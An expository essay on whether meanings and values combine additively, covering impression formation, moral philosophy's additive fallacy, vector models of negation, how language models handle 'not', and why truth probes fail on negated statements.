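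Some negative words have come to express degree more than criticism. Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, found that this tends to happen to adverbs made from negative evaluative adjectives, as in "horribly warm". "Brutally honest" seems to work similarly, since it suggests a high degree of honesty as well as a harsh manner. A vector for "brutally" could include extra honesty to account for this, but adding that vector to "dishonest" would then represent "brutally dishonest" as more honest than "dishonest".

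### Judging people from several traits

In the 1960s, the psychologist Norman Anderson asked people how much they would like someone with a given list of traits. He compared a rule that adds the values of the traits with one that averages them with a neutral starting impression. In this invented example, a highly favorable trait is worth 3, a mildly favorable one 1, and the starting impression is worth 0 and has the same weight as one trait.

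| Traits | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two highly favorable | 6 | 2.0 |
| Two highly and two mildly favorable | 8 | 1.6 |
| Four highly favorable | 12 | 2.4 |

Anderson's results favored averaging. Mild praise did not improve an already very favorable impression and tended to lower it, while additional strong praise improved it.

Averaging produces an interaction when we compare a trait's presence with its absence. With the same numbers, the highly favorable trait alone gives 1.5, the mild one alone gives 0.5, and both together give 1.33 instead of the sum, 2. The interaction disappears if every description has the same number of traits with the same weights, because the average is then just the sum divided by a constant. Averaging therefore departs only mildly from addition. As with addition, replacing a trait with a better one improves the result, whatever the other traits are.

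Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016) challenged that last property in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*. They argued that people infer someone's aims from moral traits, and the chance of achieving those aims from competence and sociability. If what matters is the value of the aim times the chance of success, competence acts as a multiplier. Suppose achieving a good aim is worth 10 and achieving a bad one is worth −10. Raising the chance of success from 20% to 80% then changes the expected value from 2 to 8 for the good aim, and from −2 to −8 for the bad one.

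In one study, 99 students rated descriptions that paired a moral trait with another trait. Competence improved impressions of moral people by 1.88 standard deviations and of immoral people by 1.20. In another, 640 people read short stories about characters with good or bad goals, and the corresponding figures were 1.63 and 0.14. These results could still be consistent with addition, because impressions of immoral people were already near the bottom of the scale, where equal changes in opinion may produce smaller changes in ratings.

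A third study's result is harder to explain by the choice of scale. The researchers told 113 students one of a person's traits and asked which other trait they would prefer that person to have. The students preferred moral people to be competent and sociable, but immoral people to be incompetent and unsociable. Stretching or compressing a scale never changes which of two options ranks higher, so no choice of scale can remove this reversal.

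The reversal was less clear when the question was about impressions. Another 225 people said how their opinion of a man called Mike would change if they learned more about him. If Mike was very immoral, they expected to think worse of him for being sociable, and perhaps for being competent, but also for being unsociable or incompetent.

Moral traits combined more simply. In the last study, 250 people read about someone who was extremely good or bad in one moral respect. They expected to think better of a very uncompassionate person if they learned that the person was honest, and better of a very dishonest person if they learned that the person was compassionate. Learning that these people were competent or sociable made no detectable difference. Honesty therefore still counted in favor of a very uncompassionate person, though this alone doesn't show whether it contributed a constant amount.

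### The additive fallacy

People's judgments could be mistaken, and moral philosophers have asked whether value itself adds. In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of a painting with two contrasting halves. The painting may be good because of the contrast, which neither half contains.

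Organic unities cast doubt on a common form of argument. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected that anyone who argues this way assumes a factor makes the same difference in every case. Killing a murderous attacker in self-defence, for instance, may be no worse than letting the attacker die, but it doesn't follow that killing an innocent person is no worse than letting one die. Researchers make a similar assumption when they extract an honesty direction from one kind of text and apply it to another.

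The additive side can reply that we have chosen the wrong factors. In a view that Brown takes from Kant, happiness is good for virtuous people and bad for vicious ones. These are Brown's illustrative values:

| Person | Value | Happy? | Gets what they deserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | No | No |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | No | Yes |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | Yes | No |

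Happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one, so virtue and happiness interact. The philosopher Graham Oddie proposed replacing happiness with desert, which is satisfied when virtuous people are happy and vicious people are not. Virtue then adds 4 and desert adds 2, and the sums match all four values.

This works only because the best and worst values have the same total as the middle two (6 + 0 = 4 + 2). If the best value were 7, no two independent yes-or-no factors would fit. Brown shows that an additive account is always possible if we allow more parts. One such part is the fact that a person is not both virtuous and happy, and there is a similar part for each of the other three combinations. Each person has the three parts that rule out the other combinations. If the parts have values of −2, 0, 2 and 4, in the order of the table, the value for the virtuous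 and happy person is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6.

Brown concludes that additivity places no real limit on the values of such combinations, and matters only where parts can exist on their own, like the halves of a painting. But the scheme needs a separate number for every combination, so ten yes-or-no concepts would need 1,024. Nobody could work out the value of a new combination from the values of the ten concepts, which was the reason for adding them.

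A better reply is that only the most basic considerations add. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling imagines two villains who each try to flip one of two switches, where a bomb explodes only if exactly one of them succeeds. People ought to panic if exactly one villain succeeds, but no weighted sum of the two successes produces that result. A defender of addition can reply that the real reason to panic is the explosion, and that the switches interact only in causing it. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends addition in a similar way, starting from the things that people value for their own sake.

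The same reply could cover competence, if what ultimately matters is the help or harm that a competent person causes. Value may then add, but there is still an interaction in the facts that determine how much help or harm the person causes. A researcher who steers with a competence vector would still have to account for that interaction.

### Does cruelty split into parts?

Finding more basic considerations may require taking value concepts apart. Philosophers such as R. M. Hare held that "cruel" combines a description, roughly that someone willingly causes suffering, with a separate condemnation. John McDowell doubted that the description can be separated from the condemnation. He argued that someone who doesn't understand why people condemn cruelty might be unable to tell which new cases count as cruel. Such a person might not see, for example, why a well-timed silence can be cruel when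 a painful operation usually isn't. Defenders of the split answer that a description can be complicated and hard to put into words without being evaluative.

Even if Hare was right, adding the parts might not produce the concept. To call an act cruel is to condemn it for the suffering it causes. Suppose a surgeon performs a painful but necessary operation and cheats the patient over the bill. The surgeon causes suffering and acts badly, so both parts are present, but the operation isn't cruel. The sum of "causes suffering" and "bad" doesn't show whether the suffering is the reason the act is bad.

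### Honest and cruel: a worked case

The three columns below give invented values for four remarks to someone who has written a bad short story. They differ only in the value of the remark that is both honest and cruel.

| Remark | Honesty helps equally | Honesty helps less | Honesty makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest and kind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest and kind | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dishonest and cruel | −4 | −4 | −4 |
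| Honest and cruel | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Interaction term | 0 | −2 | −4 |

A sum fits the first column exactly if honesty adds 3 and cruelty subtracts 4. In the second column, honesty adds 3 to a kind remark but only 1 to a cruel one, so fitting the scores on this scale requires an interaction term. But both columns rank the four remarks in the same order, so stretching the lower end of the second column's scale would remove the interaction.

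No such change can make addition fit the third column, where honesty improves a kind remark and makes a cruel one worse. Someone might judge this way because a true insult is harder to dismiss than a false one. A defender of addition could introduce another consideration, "using the truth to wound", with a value of −4, but this would be equivalent to adding the interaction term, because the consideration would apply only to the fourth remark.

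Landy and colleagues found that honesty improves impressions of uncompassionate people. This counts against the third column, at least for judgments of character, but the first two remain possible. The finding may not hold for single remarks, which people may judge differently from the person who makes them.

Yes-or-no verdicts would give much less information than these values. There are 16 ways to label the four remarks acceptable or unacceptable, and a sum with an adjustable threshold can reproduce 14 of them. The two exceptions are "honest or cruel, but not both", which a linear probe also cannot identify when the parts add, and its opposite, "both or neither". All three columns give the same verdicts if the threshold is just below 0, so a researcher who wants to detect an interaction should ask people to rate or rank the remarks.

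## Negation, in word vectors and in language models

People often describe the behavior they want from a model by what it should avoid, asking for remarks that are not cruel or advice that is not harmful. A researcher who has a direction for harm might try to get harmless advice by subtracting that direction. Whether this works depends on how "not" changes a concept, and vector addition represents that change poorly.

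Suppose "not" had its own vector n, so that "not good" was good + n and "not bad" was bad + n. Then

(good + n) − (bad + n) = good − bad

If "not" added the same vector n to every word, "not good" would be as far above "not bad" as "good" is above "bad", but negation should reverse their order. A double negation would add 2n, so it could return to the original word only if n were zero. If "not" instead swapped "good" and "bad", the interaction term (the difference between the shifts "not" gives the two words) would be twice as long as the distance between the words.

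Negation is difficult because "not" applies to almost any concept, so by itself it gives no information about what is true instead. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Amphibian" suggests wrong answers such as "frog", and "not" alone doesn't suggest "mammal".

Reversing a word's vector with a minus sign, instead of adding n, does not help much. Words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, report a cosine of about 0.5 between "love" and "hate". The reversed vector for "love" therefore has a cosine of about −0.5 with "hate", which is a worse match than a vector at right angles to "hate".

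### Negating a word vector

Researchers have proposed several better rules. We can compare them using made-up vectors of two numbers, the first for how much a word is about quality and the second for how favorable it is. Let "good" be (4, 2), "okay" (4, 0) and "bad" (4, −2). The cosine between "good" and "bad" is 0.6, so these opposites are also close together.

| Rule | "Not good" | "Not bad" |
|---|---|---|
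| Add the fixed vector (0, −4) | (4, −2) | (4, −6) |
| Multiply the whole vector by −1 | (−4, −2) | (−4, 2) |
| Project "okay" away from the word | (0.8, −1.6) | (0.8, 1.6) |
| Keep the first number, multiply the second by −0.5 | (4, −1) | (4, 1) |
| Average the other words in the category | (4, −1) | (4, 1) |

Adding a fixed vector for "not" turns "good" into "bad" but makes "not bad" three times as unfavorable as "bad". Multiplying a word's vector by −1 reverses the value correctly but also reverses the topic.

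Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, proposed removing from one vector whatever it shares with another:

a NOT b = a − (a·b / b·b) b

For "okay NOT good", a·b is 16 and b·b is 20, so the rule subtracts 0.8 times the vector for "good", leaving a vector perpendicular to "good". The amount that projection subtracts depends on how much of b was in a, unlike when a fixed vector is added. In the same year, Widdows and Stanley Peters also defined other logical operators for word vectors.

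Projection suits search engines, because someone who types "web NOT internet" wants documents unrelated to the internet. But *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* (Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues, 2017) argues that it is too strict for ordinary language. Someone who is Italian but not Roman still has a lot in common with Romans, including a language. In the table, projection cuts the first number from 4 to 0.8, even though "not good" is as much about quality as "good" is.

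The rule also needs a starting word, a, which "not good" alone doesn't supply, so any vector perpendicular to "good" would qualify. Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, avoids this by representing words as matrices. In the simplest case, the matrix P for "good" projects any vector onto the line through "good". The matrix for "not good" is then I − P, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Applying I − P to "okay" gives (0.8, −1.6) again, and negating twice gives back P.

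Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, thought that a double negation should not return to the original word's meaning. They split a word's vector into a domain, such as color or quality, and a value within that domain. Negation keeps the domain and multiplies the value by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1. If "bad" has a value of −2 and μ is 0.5, "not bad" has a value of 1, which is less favorable than "good" at 2. "Not not bad" then has a value of −0.5, only slightly unfavorable.

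They also worked out what "not" must be if this rule holds for every word. In their model, each word has a vector v for its content and a matrix M for its effect on other words. The content of "not good" is

M(not) v(good) + M(good) v(not)

If M(not) keeps the domain and multiplies the value by −μ, the first term does everything the rule requires. The second term would then add something different for each word, because "good", "blue" and other words have different matrices. It must be zero for all of them, so v(not) is zero. On this account, "not" has no content of its own and only changes the content of other words.

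In the derivation, adding the matrices also caused a problem. If the matrix of "not blue" is the sum of the matrices of "not" and "blue", then "not" also affects "car" in "a car that is not blue", and the phrase describes something that is not quite a car. Hermann and colleagues therefore gave each word a weight that controls how much its matrix carries over into the larger phrase, and set the weight of "not" to zero. But their proposal was purely theoretical, and Kruszewski and colleagues did not see how to learn separate domain and value features from text on a large scale.

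### Negation as a set of alternatives

When people in conversation say what something is not, they usually suggest what it might be instead. "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" sounds natural, while "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver" does not, although both are logically fine. To measure this, Kruszewski and colleagues took 50 nouns, paired each with many alternatives, and asked people to rate the plausibility of the resulting sentences from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4.1 for alternatives close to the noun in word-vector space and 1.2 for unrelated words.

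Kruszewski and colleagues found that the cosine between the negated noun and the alternative predicted the ratings almost as well as they estimated was possible. Words with opposite meanings are hard to tell apart because they appear in similar contexts, but that same similarity helps identify good alternatives to a negated word. They concluded that negation should be treated as a function that takes the negated word and gives a probability for each word that could follow, rather than as an operation that produces a single vector.

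These probabilities also depend on the kind of sentence. "This is not a castle, it is a prince" is odd, but "There is no castle here, but there is a prince" is reasonable. Alternatives that people simply associate with the noun had a median rating of 1.6 in the first kind of sentence and 4.1 in the second. *Composing Conversational Negation* (2021) suggests that an unusual context, such as a science-fiction film about hamster-sized planets, could make even "This is not a hamster; this is a planet" believable.

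Similarity alone would probably give poor alternatives to a negated value word. The neighbors of "harmful" are likely to include "damaging" as well as "harmless", but someone who says a plant is not harmful rarely means that it is damaging.

Naito and colleagues handle opposites by first choosing a category. The opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents but "daughter" in the relationship between parent and child. If c is the average vector of the words in the category, weighted by frequency, and p is the share of their occurrences that belong to the word w, then

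v(not w) − c ≈ −[p / (1 − p)] × (v(w) − c)

The minus sign works here because it reverses only the word's position relative to the rest of the category. They derived the formula by first showing that the vector for "one of these words" is approximately the weighted average of the words' vectors. Within the category of "good", "okay" and "bad", "not good" means "okay or bad", so its vector is approximately the weighted average of the vectors for those two words. The center c is an average of the vectors for "good" and "not good", so the two lie on opposite sides of c.

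If the three words are equally common, p is 1/3 and the factor is −1/2. "Not good" is then at (4, −1), where Hermann's rule puts it with μ = 0.5. The weakening no longer needs a separate constant, because it follows from having "okay" among the alternatives. Without "okay", the factor is −1 and "not good" is the same as "bad".

The averaging step has good support. Naito and colleagues made 500 artificial words, each standing for either of two real words in the training text, and the learned vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the predicted ones. The evidence for the negation formula is much weaker, since it comes from a plot of number vectors. When the category is the numbers from 1 to 9, 1 and 9 lie on opposite sides of its center, but they lie on the same side when the category runs from −9 to 9. The formula also doesn't specify which category to use, and the right one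 for "harmful" is not obvious.

### "Not bad" is not as good as "good"

Experiments on people support the idea that negation weakens a word. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), 78 people read phrases such as "really not quiet" and moved a mouse to the matching point on a scale between two opposites. On average, they placed negated phrases on the side of the opposite word, but closer to the middle than the opposite word itself. For example, they rated "not bad" as favorable, but less so than "good". Answers also varied more for negated phrases.

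The movements suggest that people apply the negation after a delay. The mouse drifted towards the negated adjective about half a second after the adjective appeared, then began turning towards its opposite at about 0.7 seconds. The final positions showed the same pattern when the experiment was repeated with 55 people who received no feedback on their answers.

Zuanazzi and colleagues also recorded brain activity by magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. From the recordings, a classifier could tell which of two opposite adjectives people were reading even after "not", though less accurately than without it. They took this as evidence that negation weakens the brain's representation of an adjective rather than inverting it. The mouse positions are more direct evidence about meaning, because recordings from someone who has just read "bad" may show traces of the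 word whatever "not" does to its meaning.

As with the modal verbs, no fixed vector can move "good" down the scale and "bad" up.

### Models that respond to "not" and still answer wrongly

Language models might have learned a better rule than addition. Zhou and colleagues tested this on six open models with 648 items, made by writing 162 questions in four formats each. Each item is a pair of prompts that differ only in a word such as "not" or "cannot", and each prompt has one correct answer. They counted a response as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher score than the other prompt's answer, so guessing would get 50%.

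| Model | Correct, positive prompts | Correct, negated prompts | Items that shift the right way | Correct, negated prompts, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

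The models did little better than chance on negated prompts, producing completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in at least 95% of items, adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right answer. For example, the log-odds of "bird" over "dog" might fall sharply, from 5 to 1, but "bird" would still have a probability of 73% if these were the only two answers.

The low scores probably come from a bias towards the positive answer that formed early in training, rather than from guessing. Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo-2 at several points in its training and found that accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first and then recovered. If the model had been guessing, its accuracy would have stayed near 50%.

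They traced the bias to attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. From a chosen layer onwards, they let each token draw only on itself and on the first token in the text, which contains no useful information. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, and the best layer to start from was always in the second half of the model. Late attention therefore seems to promote words that often occur with the negated concept, such as "bird" with "fly". These figures somewhat overstate the gain because they use the best layer for each model, and accuracy remained far below that on positive prompts.

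Recent commercial models have similar trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks to make 105,048 examples. One is "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a sensible answer. When the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they changed their answer to the negated version in only 29% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 48% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 60% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

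When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave another answer of the right kind, such as a different city. They were more likely to repeat the original answer when they had been more confident in it. Some of the repetition may come from the questions. People rarely ask what is not the capital of a country, so a model could treat the "not" as a mistake.

### Construction and suppression

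A model could complete "A substance that is not a gas is a" in two ways. It could activate words for substances in general and suppress those related to gases, or it could construct a representation of "not a gas" that promotes "solid" and "liquid". Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, though construction was more common.

Attention in the early layers first copies information about "not" to the position of the negated concept. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could separate negated from positive concepts almost perfectly along one direction. Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that the hidden state at this stage is the sum of a vector for "not" and a vector for the concept, but they say such a sum cannot explain how the model arrives at the right answer.

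Around layer 14, attention moves information from the negated concept to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Switching off attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. To see what the attention carried, Zhou and colleagues converted its output into scores for words. When "gas" was negated, the output promoted "solid", and when "in Asia" was negated, it promoted "America". In more than 80% of examples, at least one of the ten most promoted tokens in some middle layer was related to the negated phrase. The output suppressed tokens related to the original concept in just over 30%. These percentages are probably on the high side, because another language model judged which tokens were related and one match in any of several layers was enough.

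Yoon and colleagues found a different sequence in four models, with the most detailed results for Gemma 3 12B. Information about negation passes through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and reaches the last token in the middle layers. It changes the hidden state there in much the same way regardless of the question. At layer 22, these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean.

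Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. To test whether it matters, they subtracted the mean change from the hidden state of negated questions on which the model had changed its answer. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases and moved the outputs of later layers back towards those for the original question.

After the signal arrives, some attention heads (units that each gather one kind of information) retrieve less of the original answer. Others bring in more information about the category of answer, and certain neurons promote a default answer from that category, such as "Paris" among capitals. The default depends little on which answer the model has to avoid. The model is especially likely to repeat the original answer when it is also the default.

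When the model fails to change its answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In successful cases, negation cut the share of one head's attention on words that lead to the original answer, such as "Spain", from 36% to 9%. In failures, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections for answers it was more confident in. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark they trained on and from 47% to 85% on the other five. The size of the correction that negation requires therefore depends on the input.

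### How one signal can have different effects

It may seem odd that the same signal can remove "Madrid" from one answer and "Tokyo" from another. A nonlinear unit makes this possible. Suppose a unit that supports "Madrid" outputs

max(0, evidence for Madrid − 5 × negation signal)

and another unit does the same for "Tokyo". A question about Spain might give 3 units of evidence for Madrid and none for Tokyo, and a question about Japan might give 4 for Tokyo and none for Madrid. Without negation, the outputs for Spain are 3 and 0. With a signal of 1, both outputs are 0, so "Madrid" has lost 3 and "Tokyo" nothing. On the question about Japan, the same signal takes 4 from "Tokyo" and nothing from "Madrid".

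The signal is added, but it removes however much support was there. If the units were linear, the signal would lower both outputs by 5 on either question, and the original answer would still have the higher output. The signal therefore resembles "not" in Hermann and colleagues' account, which has no content of its own and acts on the content of other words.

In image search, CLIP, a widely used model, turns a caption and an image into one vector each and scores the match by their dot product, with no nonlinear step afterwards. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP ranked images in almost the same order for captions of the form "a dog" and "no dog" (rank correlation 0.94). The change from a concept to its negation also had a fairly consistent direction across concepts (cosine 0.62).

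If "no dog" is represented as dog + n, where n is a fixed vector for "no", an image with vector v gets the score v·dog + v·n. The second term is the same for "no cat", so it cannot lower the "no dog" score specifically for dogs and the "no cat" score specifically for cats. For captions of the form "no X", CLIP scored an image without X above an image with X only 11% of the time. Versions fine-tuned to handle negation or composition did so 9% to 19% of the time. When Alshehri and colleagues used CLIP only to estimate the probability p that X was present, and computed 1 − p outside the model, the figure rose to 89%.

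The two studies of language models disagree about when the alternative appears. According to Zhou and colleagues, middle-layer attention delivers a representation of "not a gas" that already favors "solid". According to Yoon and colleagues, the signal that reaches the last token is mostly generic, and later layers produce the alternative. Both studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference between models doesn't obviously explain the disagreement.

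The prompts may explain it better. A model can learn to link "not a gas" to the few other common states of matter, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city, so there is no particular concept to construct. Also, a change with a cosine of 0.85 to the shared direction has more than a quarter of its squared length outside that direction, and this part could carry some information about the alternative. Subtracting the negation signal on the prompts of Zhou and colleagues would help settle this.

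Their explanations of failure are more similar. One is that late attention promotes the original answer, and the other is that negation doesn't suppress it enough. Both could be true of the same failure, since the answer depends on which influence is stronger.

### Adding a direction to flip a sentence

Adding one vector can still sometimes negate a sentence. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, collected pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight" in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they computed a negation direction as the difference in means over 150 pairs. While a model translated other sentences, they added a multiple of this direction to introduce negation or subtracted one to remove it.

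A flip counted only if the translation had the intended polarity, was in the right language and otherwise kept its content. Across six models and four languages, adding the direction flipped 60% to 99% of sentences, and subtracting it flipped 75% to 100%. Random directions almost never worked. The direction from English sentences also worked well in the other languages, though the success rate for one model was only 48% in one case. Cosine similarities between directions from different languages ranged from 0.48 to 0.82.

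The direction also captures negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, a model translated a negated Chinese sentence using an opposite or a negative prefix, as in "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

This is strong evidence for addition, because the same vector worked on sentences with unrelated verbs. Polarity and content must be at least partly separate in these hidden states. However, translation requires less of the model than the other tasks, because a model can translate "She is not happy" by carrying over "happy" and "not" without working out what she is instead. Nguyen and colleagues also added the direction to every token of the source sentence, at 2, 4 or 6 times its natural length, so their intervention was stronger than an ordinary "not".

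Adding a vector also differs from logical negation, which makes an affirmative statement negative and a negative one affirmative. The vector shifts every sentence the same way, so Nguyen and colleagues had to add it to affirmative sentences and subtract it from negative ones, which requires knowing beforehand which kind each sentence is.

### "Not harmful" and minus harm

None of these experiments subtracted a harm vector, but they suggest several ways that doing so could go wrong. Suppose a dangerous instruction, a careless remark and a cake recipe have 3, 1 and 0 units of harm along a direction d. Subtracting 2d from each gives 1, −1 and −2. The instruction is still harmful, and the recipe, which needed no change, is now the furthest from zero.

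The meaning of −2 units of harm depends on how the researcher found the direction. If d is the average of harmful texts minus the average of helpful ones, a text at −2 may have moved towards helpfulness. If the researcher compared harmful texts with neutral ones, the data don't show what lies beyond neutral. The researcher could avoid overshooting by using Widdows's projection rule, with the hidden state as a and the harm vector as b. The rule subtracts from each hidden state only its component along the harm vector, so all three texts would end at zero.

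"This mushroom is not harmful" is a statement about harm, just as "not blue" is about color, so setting the harm component of a hidden state to zero is not the same as representing "not harmful". Removing that component could remove the topic along with the judgment. For example, to warn someone against mixing bleach and ammonia, a model has to represent the harm that the warning is meant to prevent. If the harm vector carries that information, subtracting it could make the model's advice more dangerous.

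"Not harmful" also covers several alternatives, such as remarks that are kind, useful or merely dull. If people treat "harmful" like the adjectives that Zuanazzi and colleagues tested, they will take "not harmful" to mean something weaker than "beneficial". The right amount to subtract then depends on which alternatives the researcher means, and a harm vector doesn't contain that information.

If a researcher pairs "The mushroom is harmful" with "The mushroom is not harmful", the sentences differ only by "not", so the difference in means could be largely the negation direction of Nguyen and colleagues with its sign reversed. Subtracting it might put "not" into sentences that have nothing to do with harm.

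Adding "safe" and "not safe" to the examples balances the negations. The researcher can then subtract the average of "safe" and "not harmful" from the average of "harmful" and "not safe". If "not" simply adds a vector, however, the two averages are the same and their difference is zero. As with "honest or harsh, but not both", a linear probe can separate the two groups only if "not" interacts with the two concepts. Probes for truth need a similar interaction to handle negated statements. A direction for mentions of harm needs no such interaction, and a researcher who tests it only on affirmative sentences could easily mistake it for a direction for harm.

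The layer a vector comes from probably matters too. Houghton and colleagues found that interactions between words and grammatical classes grew with depth. In Llama, "not" reaches the negated concept by layer 4, while the alternatives appear most clearly around layer 14. A harm vector from the early layers may therefore respond to "harmful" and "not harmful" in much the same way.

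## Reading truth and honesty under negation and changed context

Research on truth showed the risk of testing a probe only on affirmative sentences. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on statements containing "not", and researchers eventually worked out why.

Whether a statement is true doesn't determine whether the speaker is honest. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and tells a visitor so is wrong but honest. If they say Canberra to mislead the visitor, they are dishonest even though the statement is true. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a model's lie as a false statement that the model outputs despite "knowing" the truth, so a lie detector has to establish what the model "knows" as well as what it asserted. With most truth probes, the researcher gives the model a finished statement and checks whether the probe can classify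 it as true or false from the hidden state at the last token. The model isn't asserting the statement, so this doesn't test its honesty.

### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to recognize from a language model's hidden states whether a statement was true. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth to check that the networks had learned more than the facts of one subject, and the results were fairly good.

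Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b and added a test in which they negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy on scientific facts at three layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

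| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated, after training on affirmative statements about other subjects | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated, after training on their affirmative versions and on other negations | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

Accuracy in the middle row is below chance, so the probes still detected a signal, but they tended to label true negated statements false and false ones true. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative version of every test statement, raised accuracy only slightly above chance.

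Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to make this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. However, a probe can make both terms zero by giving 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it, regardless of whether the statements are true. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by standardizing the hidden states of the two groups separately, but the probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests still learned this shortcut. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, on a measure where 50% is the lowest possible score.

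Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that probes probably learn some property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because researchers can only train on statements they can label.

### Truth times polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions instead of one. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Once the average hidden state has been subtracted, the part of h that depends on truth is approximately

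h ≈ τg + τπp

Here g is a general truth direction, whose contribution depends only on whether the statement is true. The contribution of p depends on truth times polarity, so it changes sign when the statement contains "not". True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along g + p, while true and false negated statements differ along g − p. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes a truth direction from each kind of statement, then adds the two to get g and subtracts them to get p, up to scale.

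For example, let g be (1, 0) and p be (0, 1.2). A probe trained on affirmative statements would learn the weights (1, 1.2). Its score is the dot product of these weights with the hidden state, and a positive score means "true".

| Statement | τ | π | Hidden state | Score, affirmative-trained probe | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 1.2) | 2.44 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1.2) | −2.44 | −1 |
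| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −1.2) | −0.44 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.2) | 0.44 | −1 |

The affirmative-trained probe gets both negated statements wrong, while a probe along g gets all four statements right. In general, the affirmative-trained probe scores a true negated statement as (g + p)·(g − p), which is the squared length of g minus the squared length of p, so it fails whenever p is longer than g. If p were (0, 0.8), the score would be 0.36 and the probe would be right.

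The τπp part is an interaction term. Applying the formula for I to truth and polarity gives

I = h(true, affirmative) − h(true, negated) − h(false, affirmative) + h(false, negated) = 4p

or (0, 4.8) in the example. If truth and polarity simply added, p would be zero and a probe trained on affirmative statements would work on negated ones.

Which term is the interaction depends on which two factors we start from, though. A model reading "Paris is not in Japan" has to work out whether the sentence is true from the bare claim, "Paris is in Japan", and the word "not". The product τπ is 1 exactly when the bare claim is true, so p represents the truth of the bare claim, and g represents the result of combining it with "not". As with "harmful" and "not safe", g would be zero if the bare claim and "not" simply added, so a truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements is evidence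 that the model does more than add.

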